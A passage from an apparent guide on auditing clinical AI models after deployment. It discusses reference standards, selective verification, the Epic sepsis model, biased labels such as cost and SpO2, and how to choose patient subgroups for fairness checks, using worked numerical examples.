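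Next, the team can check how staff respond to the model's output. The comparison by Alsan and colleagues adapts easily to an AI alert. Among patients with the same score, the team can compare how often and how soon each group gets the next test or treatment. If the groups differ, retraining the model may not help, because the problem could lie in the staff's response. Differences in treatment times also have fewer possible explanations than differences in deaths, although the team still has to account for how ill the patients were.

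Data on deaths, complications and readmissions come last. They help the team judge how much harm a known error does and whether correcting it helps patients. They can also reveal problems that an accuracy check would miss, such as a correct alert that nobody answers. An unexplained difference in outcomes is a good reason to recheck the tool's accuracy. Similar outcomes don't show that the tool works equally well for everyone, especially when an alert leads to treatment that prevents the event it predicted.

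## Finding a reference standard for a clinical AI model

Few clinical AI models have a reference standard as good as the blood gas test is for pulse oximeters. Once a model is in use, the true answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*).

What can serve as the reference depends on the type of model.

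| Type of AI | Possible reference standard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Image reader | Biopsy, later scan or expert reading | Doctors seldom follow up a scan that looks clear |
| Deterioration alert | Whether the patient got worse | Staff may act on the alert and prevent the event |
| Risk score that allocates care | Later costs, admissions or diagnoses | These depend partly on who gets care |
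| Generative model that writes text | The patient's record and expert judgment | Many different texts could be acceptable |

If the reference standard makes more errors in one group of patients than in another, it can hide a real gap in the model's performance between those groups or create a false one.

### Answers that arrive late

An AI model might classify a chest scan as clear, and a doctor might find the patient's tumor two years later. By then the developer may have replaced the model, so an audit based on final diagnoses would evaluate a version that nobody uses.

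*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an outcome that can be measured sooner as an early warning. If a model predicts 30-day survival, the hospital can check how well it predicts five-day survival. But patients who die within five days are usually very ill already, and their deaths are probably easier to predict. The model could get worse at recognizing slower declines while its five-day performance stayed the same, so the team still needs the 30-day results.

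A hospital can find diagnoses made elsewhere by linking its records to cancer registries, death records and other hospitals' data. Linkage requires legal agreements and reliable patient matching, and it finds only diagnosed disease. A patient who moves away or can't afford a follow-up appointment will look healthy. If this happens more often in one group, the model's false negative rate in that group will look lower than it is.

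### Scans the model calls clear

Selective verification affected the oximeter audits because doctors chose whose blood to test. When an AI model reads scans, its output influences who gets tested further, because a flagged scan leads to more testing and a clear scan usually ends the investigation.

In this invented example, a model reads 5,000 chest X-rays from each of two groups. Every flagged patient gets a CT scan, which settles whether a nodule is present. Some unflagged patients later have a CT for unrelated reasons.

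| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients, all given a CT | 500 | 500 |
| Nodules found in flagged patients | 150 | 150 |
| Unflagged patients | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Unflagged patients who later had a CT | 900 | 150 |
| Nodules found in those patients | 18 | 3 |
| False negative rate from known cases | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Corrected false negative rate | 37.5% | 37.5% |

In group A, the known cases give a false negative rate of 18 ÷ (150 + 18), or 10.7%. To correct this, the analyst assumes that unflagged patients without a CT have nodules as often as those with one. The later CTs found nodules in 18 of 900 patients, or 2%. At that rate, the model missed 90 nodules among all 4,500 unflagged patients, and its false negative rate is 90 ÷ (150 + 90), or 37.5%. The same calculation gives 37.5% in group B. Without the correction, the false negative rate looks five times lower in the group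 with the poorest follow-up.

The correction depends heavily on that assumption. Patients who get a later CT often have symptoms, so nodules are probably more common among them than among other unflagged patients. An analyst can make the correction within groups of patients with similar age and symptoms, but can't adjust for reasons for ordering a CT that aren't in the record. The result for group B is also based on three nodules, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 63%.

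Reviewing a random sample of unflagged scans avoids the assumption, but it takes a lot of radiologists' time when the disease is rare. If 2% of unflagged patients have a nodule, radiologists must read about 50 scans for each nodule they could find. Hospitals also can't easily justify exposing people to the radiation of a CT scan without a medical reason.

More often, experts reread the original images. They should not see the model's answer, which might sway them, and the sample should include both flagged and unflagged scans so that they can't guess it. Using two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, makes the result more reliable but costs more. Even then, the experts are reading the same image the model used, so if a rib hides the nodule, the experts and the model may all miss it.

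Developers sometimes save expert time by having software produce the reference labels. *False Confidence* (2026) tested this practice on models that outline the bones of the neck, scoring the same predictions against expert outlines and then against another model's outlines. None of the 63 fairness comparisons was statistically significant with the expert outlines, but 11 were with the machine outlines.

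The predictions also appeared more accurate against the machine's outlines, with an overlap score of about 0.97 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.89 against the experts' outlines. Both models had learned partly from the same expert outlines, so their results resembled each other more than either resembled the truth. The gap between groups shrank, but scores within each group varied only about a quarter as much, which made small differences look significant.

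Errors in the labels can make the measured gap smaller or larger than the true one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found both effects after deliberately corrupting reference outlines. A developer who retrained a model to close the measured gap could therefore widen the true one. According to *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), many datasets of this kind, including some that companies use to develop products, have partly automated labels. A hospital should ask who or what produced the labels before it relies on a developer's fairness results.

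### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. No single test can determine whether a patient has it, so analysts derive a label from the diagnoses, laboratory results and treatments in the patient's record. In 2018, Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the hospital's alert setting, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) even though it flagged 18% of all stays. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

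Epic had reported better results. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone. The researcher considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical use. Epic and the researchers therefore disagreed partly about the reference standard.

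A sepsis warning is most useful before doctors suspect the disease, but the model could use antibiotic orders as an input, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and narrowed the set of predictions in steps.

| Predictions included | Area under the ROC curve | Sepsis cases flagged |
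|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment, the model did no better than chance. Some of the drop may be because earlier predictions rest on less data. But a hospital that looked only at the first row would have greatly overestimated how much warning the model gave.

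Epic disputed the study's implications for hospitals. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organizations using other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model's first version with widely varying areas under the curve, from 0.47 to 0.83.

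Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and it does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, or from 0.80 to 0.90 when only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis were counted. At an alert threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

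The reference standard still missed sepsis that nobody recognized, because a patient counted as having sepsis only with signs of organ damage, a culture of blood or another body fluid, and at least two doses of antibiotics. If the model also missed a patient with unrecognized sepsis, the study recorded a correct negative, and if the model flagged the patient, it recorded a false alarm.

This limits what the fairness check can establish. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, apart from those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. But if doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the overlooked patients are missing from that group's cases. The check also compared areas under the curve, which can hide a gap in false negative rates. At one hospital, the study excluded 30% of sepsis cases because the model couldn't reliably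 score patients without a blood count in the first hour. If one group waits longer for blood tests, this exclusion will remove more of its cases.

In a more complete audit, doctors would review a random sample of charts, including those of patients who never received antibiotics, without seeing the scores. They could also judge when treatment should have begun. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians about eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis. An alert 4 hours before that point would have come about 3 hours after the clinicians would have started antibiotics, on average.

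### Alerts that change the outcome

An alert can also change the label. If it prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert looks correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the new model's accuracy. They found that sepsis rates didn't change when hospitals switched versions, which is somewhat reassuring, but the old version also sent alerts, so the comparison can't detect an effect that both versions had.

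The opposite happens when the alert leads to treatment that works. The patient stays well, and the record shows a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) points out that a model therefore looks worse the more events it helps to prevent.

This can produce a subgroup gap in the wrong direction. Suppose, again with invented counts, that 100 patients in each of two groups would get worse without an alert, and the model flags 70 of them in each group. Staff respond faster in group A.

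| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who would get worse | 70 | 70 |
| Events that staff prevent | 35 | 10 |
| Flagged patients who still get worse | 35 | 60 |
| Unflagged patients who get worse | 30 | 30 |
| Apparent false negative rate | 46% | 33% |
| True false negative rate | 30% | 30% |

In group A, the record contains 65 events, 30 of them without an alert, so the model seems to miss 46% of events. In group B, it seems to miss 33%. But the model works equally well in both groups, and the real problem is in group B, where staff respond too slowly. A team that trusted the apparent rates would try to improve the model for group A.

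Ansari and colleagues propose adding the prevented events back. They estimate the number of these events from the treatment's effectiveness and the increase in its use after the model was introduced. Adding 35 events in group A restores the total to 100 and the false negative rate to 30%. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones, while uncorrected sensitivity (the share of cases the model detects) had a relative error of about 40%.

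The method requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get when doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients. It also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't directly apply to the Epic sepsis model, which recalculates its score every 15 minutes. The negative predictive value, here the share of unflagged patients who stay well, needs no correction as long as the model influences care only through its alerts.

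A simpler method is to run the model silently, which means the hospital calculates scores for a few months but shows them to nobody, so they can't influence treatment or the label. This delays any benefit and tests the model only as it was before launch. Once staff depend on the alerts, turning them off may be unacceptable. Wong and colleagues thought a silent test of both Epic versions would be ideal, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

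A hospital could instead withhold the model's output for a few patients chosen at random. That would give a continuing, unbiased measure of accuracy, but Ansari and colleagues warn that it could put those patients at risk once the alert is part of standard care. Withholding the output is easier to defend when the model's benefit is still in doubt.

### When the record reflects unequal care

A risk score can accurately predict the label it was trained on and still be unfair. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied commercial software that selected patients for a program offering extra help with complex health needs. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such software to about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the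 program.

The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It did not use race. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients and found that the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, costs the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so an audit that checked only costs would have found little wrong.

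At the score that qualified people for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because Black patients had less access to care or less trust in it. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill they were. If the program had selected equally sick patients from both groups, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

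This is a general weakness of checking a model against the label it learned from. In simulations for *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a model's predictions matched a biased label in one group at every level of bias the researchers tried.

Obermeyer's team could see the problem because, besides diagnoses, they used laboratory results and blood pressure, which don't depend directly on spending. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and less well controlled diabetes. These measures served roughly the same purpose as SaO2 in the oximeter audit, although they exist only for patients who had the tests. The count of chronic conditions also depends on someone having diagnosed them, so if doctors underdiagnosed Black patients, the true gap was even larger.

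Changing the label greatly reduced the bias. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. At equal scores, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. But a model that predicts health can miss some of the patients who cost the most. In a separate experiment, the top 3% of patients ranked by a model that predicted chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for a model that predicted cost. To choose the right label, a hospital has to decide whether the program exists mainly to save money or to help the sickest patients.

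### When SpO2 is the label or an input

Developers may be tempted to use SpO2 as a label for AI because hospitals have so much of it. Suppose a developer trains a model to detect low oxygen and treats the oximeter's SpO2 reading as the truth. Among patients with low SaO2, the oximeter misses 10 of 100 with light skin and 20 of 100 with dark skin. In each group, the model flags nine in ten patients whose SpO2 is low and no one whose SpO2 is acceptable.

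| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with low SaO2 | 100 | 100 |
| Those whose SpO2 is also low | 90 | 80 |
| Patients the model flags | 81 | 72 |
| False negative rate against SpO2 | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate against SaO2 | 19% | 28% |

When the model is judged against SaO2, the oxygen saturation measured in arterial blood, it misses 9 more patients per 100 among those with dark skin than among those with lighter skin. This gap doesn't appear when the model is judged against SpO2, the pulse oximeter's estimate. Collecting more SpO2 readings wouldn't reveal the gap, because they would have the same error.

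Using SpO2 as the label can also make a better model look worse. A model that uses other signs might correctly flag 90 of the 100 patients in each group, regardless of the oximeter reading, so its actual false negative rate would be 10% in both. But an audit against SpO2 would count the patients this model caught and the oximeter missed as false alarms, about 9 with light skin and 18 with dark skin. The first model would have no false alarms, so it would look better in the audit despite missing more patients.

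Researchers do use SpO2 this way. *Continuous SpO2 Monitoring Using Reflectance Pulse Oximetry* (2025) tested wearable oximeters on 134 people with suspected sleep apnea and reported an A_RMS of 3.2 points at the wrist, within the FDA's recommended limit. The reference was a fingertip oximeter, so the figure measures agreement between two oximeters and can't by itself establish the wrist device's true error. If the fingertip device is typically off by 2 points and the two devices err independently, the wrist device's true A_RMS would be about 2.5 points. If the wrist device instead repeats the fingertip device's errors and adds its own, its true A_RMS would be about 3.8 points, which is over the limit.

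A model doesn't always reproduce the error in its labels. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model trained on oximeter readings to estimate oxygen from a person's breathing. The oximeters read higher on average for Black participants than for White participants, but the model's estimates for the two groups were closer. The researchers concluded that the model had reduced the oximeter's bias. That is plausible, since breathing reveals little about skin color, but they would need SaO2 measurements to show that the groups' true oxygen levels were similar.

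An experiment in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) supports the idea that the harm from biased labels depends on how easily a model can tell the groups apart. Researchers relabeled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained models on medical images with these labels, and tested them against correct labels. When the groups were hard to tell apart in the images, the models mostly recovered because they learned the correct pattern from the other group. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the more accuracy fell in the mislabeled group. A model that uses light passing through skin would be at particular risk.

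Bias in SpO2 does less harm when SpO2 is only one of a model's many inputs. *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning* (Martins, Matos and colleagues, 2024) used 163,396 paired readings from US intensive care patients to compare pairs of models that differed only in whether they used SpO2 or SaO2. Among patients whose oximeter read at least 3 percentage points too high, the models using SaO2 predicted 63% of deaths and those using SpO2 predicted 59%. The difference for Black patients as a group was not significant. Most Black patients had no large oximeter error, and the models also used many other signs of illness.

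The researchers could measure this effect because their label, death in hospital, doesn't depend on an oximeter. A hospital that has enough blood gas measurements can run the same comparison on its own alert. An alert that relies heavily on oxygen readings would probably be affected more than these models were.

### Grading text that a model writes

Generative models now draft discharge summaries and answer patients' questions, and there is no single correct text to compare their output with. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026), written mostly by Google employees, recommends combining three methods. Multiple-choice medical exams are easy to grade, but the questions may have appeared in the model's training data, and a good score doesn't show that the model can summarize a patient's chart. A second AI model can grade free text against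 written rules. Human experts can also grade it, more slowly, and their judgments provide the standard for checking the AI grader.

The three methods have to check for omissions as well as factual errors, because a summary can be correct in every sentence and still omit a drug allergy. A reviewer can catch an invented diagnosis fairly easily by looking for it in the record, but to catch an omission, they have to read the whole record and decide what mattered.

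AI graders make large-scale monitoring affordable, but their own errors may differ between groups. Suppose 10% of summaries contain a serious error, both for patients who spoke English and for those who used an interpreter. If the grader catches 90% of the errors in the first group and 60% in the second, the measured error rates will be 9% and 6%, and the summaries for patients who used an interpreter will look more accurate because the grader missed more of their errors.

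A hospital can detect this by having clinicians grade a random sample from each group without seeing the AI's grades. The sample must include summaries that the grader passed, for the same reason that radiologists need to review scans that a model marked as clear. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also advise choosing a grader from a different model family than the model it grades. Two similar models may make the same mistakes, much as the two bone-outlining models produced outlines that matched each other more closely than they matched the experts' outlines.

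Experts who compare a summary only with the chart will miss errors in the chart itself. If the oximeter showed 94% while the patient's SaO2 was 86%, a summary stating that oxygen was normal would match the record and still be wrong.

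## Choosing the patient groups to compare

Researchers who audited pulse oximeters knew to compare patients by skin tone. Melanin absorbs light, so they had reason to suspect that skin tone affected accuracy before anyone had collected a paired reading.

Clinical AI developers rarely have such a theory. They train a model on examples and often can't tell which features of an image or record it uses. The model might fail for patients scanned on one brand of machine, patients who need an interpreter, or older women with pacemakers.

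*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) reported that models could identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and that the obvious explanations did not account for it. Body-mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance (area under the ROC curve 0.55), while image models scored 0.92 to 0.99 even among patients of similar body-mass index. A diagnostic model could rely on a feature that nobody has identified, though this result does not show that diagnostic models use race.

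A monitoring plan for an oximeter can center on comparing patients by skin tone, but a plan for a clinical AI model needs a short list of groups the team has reason to worry about, plus a search for failures in groups the team didn't anticipate.

| Approach | What it requires | Example of a group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups fixed in advance | A reason to suspect each group | Patients scanned on one brand of machine | Misses groups nobody suspected |
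| Combinations of recorded traits | Many recorded traits for each patient | Patients with both anemia and lung disease | Produces thousands of candidates, many of them small |
| Groups found by algorithm | The images or records, and usually the model's scores | A cluster of similar images | The group may have no clear meaning |

### Groups fixed in advance

Developers who test AI for medical images usually choose the groups to compare beforehand. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the groups in FDA submissions cover patient demographics, the equipment and settings that produced the image, and the type of disease.

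*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used a list of this kind for 45,602 women, which included X-ray manufacturer, breast density, age, first or later screening, local deprivation and ethnicity. The researchers found no notable differences between AI-assisted and ordinary reading in any group, but 25 of the 29 groups had fewer than 300 positive cases. If a model's sensitivity is about 80%, the 95% confidence interval with 300 cases is roughly ±4.5 percentage points. The group scanned on Siemens machines had only 35 cases, so its interval would be about ±13 points.

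A fixed list of patient groups is easy to explain and reuse, but a gap between two groups can have several causes. Chest X-rays, for example, have two main views. The beam enters through the back in the posteroanterior (PA) view and through the chest in the anteroposterior (AP) view, which makes the heart look larger. Yayan (2026) notes in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* that the choice of view is closely tied to the patient's condition. If a model does worse on AP images, the cause may be the geometry, or those patients may be sicker and harder to diagnose.

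Differences between patients can also make a model look better in a minority group. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, a model that predicted persistent opioid use after surgery performed substantially better in Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than in White patients. The difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics. A team should therefore report both the raw gap, which shows what happens to patients, and a matched comparison, which helps explain it.

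### What race stands for

Most oximeter research uses race as a proxy for skin tone. Of the 23 oximeter studies in *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, 13 classified patients by race alone and only four by skin tone.

Grouping patients by skin tone instead of race changes how much data each group has. Marlar and colleagues had 303 readings from Black patients, but 207 readings, from 25 people, for patients who scored 6 or more on an 11-point skin-tone scale. The darker-skinned group fits the optical theory better but gives a less precise estimate.

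With AI models, race can be a proxy for factors other than skin tone. In the software that selected patients for extra help, race was associated with unequal access to care, and measuring skin tone would not have helped. For a model that reads photographs of skin, pigment is the obvious concern. For a chest X-ray model, it may be unclear what race is a proxy for. Comparing the model's performance by race is still worthwhile, but a difference between groups isn't enough to identify the cause.

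### Wrong and missing records

*Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared the race listed in medical records with the race parents reported for 4,333 children at three Michigan health systems. When a record listed a child as Black, the parent agreed at least 97% of the time. But the records listed only 71% to 91% of Black children as Black, depending on the system, and gave no race for 2% to 10% of all children.

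Two other comparisons give similar results. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites research in which records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* surveyed 117 patients at one academic center and found that recorded race differed from the patient's own answer 13% of the time.

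The effect on an audit depends on which group the misrecorded patients are recorded in. In the Michigan system with the 71% figure, 77 of 265 Black children were not recorded as Black. Of those 77, 60 were listed as "other" or had no race recorded, and only 16 were listed as White. An audit would therefore count few Black children as White, but it would leave more than a quarter of Black children out of the Black group, and they might differ from the rest. If a model missed 20% of cases in Black patients recorded as Black and 40% in those who weren't, the audit would report a 20% miss rate for Black patients, although the true rate would be about 26%.

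Errors in recorded ethnicity can make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Another of the three systems listed 109 of 203 Hispanic children as non-Hispanic. If a model missed 20% of cases in Hispanic patients and 10% in everyone else, records this inaccurate would reduce the measured gap from 10 percentage points to about 6.

### How often developers report results by group

A hospital that looks for a developer's subgroup results will often find none. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 published studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 studies gave both patient numbers and results by sex, age or race, and only eight did so for race. Newer studies were not clearly more likely to report results by group.

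A good average guarantees little about a small group. Suppose a group supplies a share x of all patients with the disease, and the model catches every case outside that group. All the missed cases then fall inside it, so

Lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ x

Walston and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 84% across studies of one chest X-ray product. Sensitivity could still be as low as 66% in a group that supplied 47% of cases, or zero in a group that supplied 14%. Real gaps are probably much smaller, but the average alone can't rule out gaps this large.

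Reports on AI devices authorized by the FDA are similarly sparse. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory affairs, describes an analysis in which 28.7% of the devices' clinical performance studies had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups. Of the 34 registered prospective trials in Lunde's census, 27% reported any subgroup analysis and three reported race or ethnicity, according to epocrates. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* adds that the trials frequently left out people who did not speak English, so those trials can't show whether a device works for these patients. Companies may have given the FDA more data than they published, but hospitals can't check unpublished data.

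### Chest X-rays and underdiagnosis

The best-known test of an AI model on a fixed list of groups is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in total. They measured the false negative rate, which is how often a model labeled a patient with disease as having "no finding."

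In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often even higher in patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the models missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. In another collection, men and patients over 80 fared worst, though few test images came from patients over 80.

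In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that the data could not show whether the models were biased. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlooked disease more often in one group, testing against those labels could hide a model's bias or make an accurate model look inaccurate, just as testing against SpO2 can.

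Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed out that the groups had different shares of healthy patients. In one collection, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. A model trained on such data will tend to give younger women higher "no finding" scores, so a single cut-off will clear more of the younger women who are ill. They did not claim that the models were fair. The gap would still harm patients, but a hospital could reduce it by adjusting the cut-off. If mislabeled images caused the gap, they would need new labels.

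Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied whether such gaps stay the same at new hospitals. They trained thousands of models on X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections. Models with better overall performance in Boston generally did better elsewhere too, but models with small gaps in Boston did not reliably have small gaps elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of finding and patient trait, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere.

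One model trained on California X-rays showed no significant difference between women and men in California. On the Boston images, it wrongly cleared ill women more often than ill men, by 3.2 percentage points, because its error rate had risen by 3.9 points in women and 0.8 in men. A hospital therefore needs to measure gaps in its own patients, even if the developer found none.

Recent models still show gaps between age groups. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, the rate at which a model wrongly reported no finding differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested one model on several datasets, and its F1 score was lowest for patients under 40 in every one. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive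 value and tends to fall where disease is rare, so part of this gap may reflect lower disease rates in younger patients.

Checking which traits a model encodes doesn't reliably identify the groups at risk, so it can't replace counting the model's errors. A model encodes a trait if an analyst can predict that trait from the model's internal representation of an image. Yang and colleagues found larger gaps in models that encoded demographic traits more strongly. But Gupta, Desai and Glocker (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found the largest gaps when they used the network layers that encoded race most weakly.

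### Combinations of recorded traits

A model may work well in patients with anemia and in patients with lung disease but poorly in patients with both. Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impossible. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) used data on 60,998 hospital stays with 91 recorded traits, which gave 34,716 possible groups defined by no more than two traits.

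The researchers, some of them FDA staff, built a deterioration model resembling an alert used at 19 hospitals. An exhaustive search found 748 groups in which it performed poorly, too many for anyone to review. Their own method first uses patients' traits to estimate where the model's errors are largest and selects the worst tenth of patients. A second program then describes those patients with rules of up to three traits. After statistical filtering, 13 groups remained.

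The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.986 overall but 0.81 in the worst group, 562 patients with anemia and nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 groups combined several traits. Checking one trait at a time would still have given useful leads, because sepsis, acute respiratory failure and low oxygen also appeared on the list by themselves.

These groups consist largely of very sick patients. The area under the curve tends to be lower when nearly everyone in a group is at high risk, because such patients are hard to rank. The model might still send an alert for most of the patients who get worse, so a hospital should compare false negative rates at its own alert setting before calling a low area under the curve a failure.

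The method also depends on which patient traits are recorded. If nobody notes that a patient needed an interpreter, no combination of recorded traits will reveal a problem with language.

### Groups found by an algorithm

An algorithm can also group patients without using recorded traits. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a model on 178,684 of the images to detect an enlarged heart, used 22,263 to learn the groups, and measured performance on the remaining 22,281.

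To form the groups, they first ran each image through CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on ordinary pictures and text, which turned it into a list of numbers describing its appearance. They compressed these numbers and added the heart model's prediction for the image. A clustering algorithm then sorted the images by similarity in appearance and prediction into 15 groups, a number the researchers chose. This method requires diagnoses to measure the errors in each group, but not to form the groups.

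| | 17 recorded groups | 15 discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an enlarged heart | 10–24% | 8–61% |
| Accuracy | 80–95% | 61–92% |
| Sensitivity | 39–60% | 10–98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82–0.91 | 0.67–0.89 |

The performance ranges come from the paper's tables. In the abstract, the highest accuracies are slightly lower, at 94% for recorded groups and 90% for discovered ones.

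The discovered groups have wider ranges than the recorded groups, but one discovered group accounts for much of the difference in accuracy. In that group, the model flagged 98% of patients with an enlarged heart and 98% of those without, so its accuracy of 61% is nearly the same as the share of patients who had the condition. Because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups, it had largely collected images that the model flags. About 39% of those flags were false alarms, which an analyst could have learned from the model's positive predictive value. Without this group, the discovered accuracies run from 76% to 92%, a range about as wide as that of the recorded groups.

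Accuracy also varies with how common the condition is in each group. Sensitivity doesn't, but it too depends on how the algorithm forms the groups, since a cluster of images with low scores will contain many missed cases. Only the group where the model flagged almost everyone had an area under the curve significantly different from that of the remaining patients.

Another group, which consisted disproportionately of men with a high body-mass index, is more informative. The model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in this group (95% confidence interval roughly 0% to 20%). Comparing patients by recorded traits did not reveal this failure, since sensitivity was 48% in men and 47% in patients with a body-mass index above 40, almost the same as the 47% overall.

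Another low-accuracy group contained many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so this is weak evidence of improvement.

The researchers also added two marks to X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, so that each appeared more often with disease. The algorithm separated all four combinations of marks without being given any information about them. Real causes of error are likely to be subtler than these marks.

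Discovered groups are best treated as leads to investigate, partly because they can be hard to interpret. Two of them had similar recorded traits, yet the model's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other. The reason is unknown, and the 39% estimate was imprecise. Replacing CLIP with a network trained on medical images produced similar gaps but different groups, several of them linked to lung disease. The study also covered only one dataset and one diagnosis.

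### Building the list

A monitoring team can combine a short fixed list with an exploratory search in the following way.

1. Write down plausible reasons for the model to fail, and name the group each one would affect. For a chest X-ray model, these might include the view, scanner manufacturer, age, sex, race and implanted devices. For a deterioration alert that uses SpO2, include skin tone, or race if nobody records skin tone. Note what each group stands for.
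2. Estimate how many patients with the condition each group will supply. If there are too few, collect data for longer or merge groups that share the same suspected cause. Keep an important small group on the list even if its confidence interval will be wide.
3. Check a sample of records against patients' own answers. Report patients with missing information as a separate group, so that they don't disappear from the audit.
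4. Fix the list, the error measure and the alert threshold before looking at any results. Six to ten groups is a reasonable start for most teams.
5. Set aside part of the data for the exploratory search. Try combinations of recorded traits first, because staff can understand them, and then cluster the images or records. Run the clustering with and without the model's scores. A group that appears only with the scores may contain little more than patients the model tends to flag or clear.
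6. Ask clinicians to examine examples from the worst groups and look for something the patients or images share.
7. Measure each suspicious gap again in new patients, since a search through thousands of groups will find some gaps by chance. If a gap persists, add the group to the fixed list. The team can do this even when nobody can explain the group, as long as it saves the rule that assigns patients to it.

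## Deciding when a gap is real

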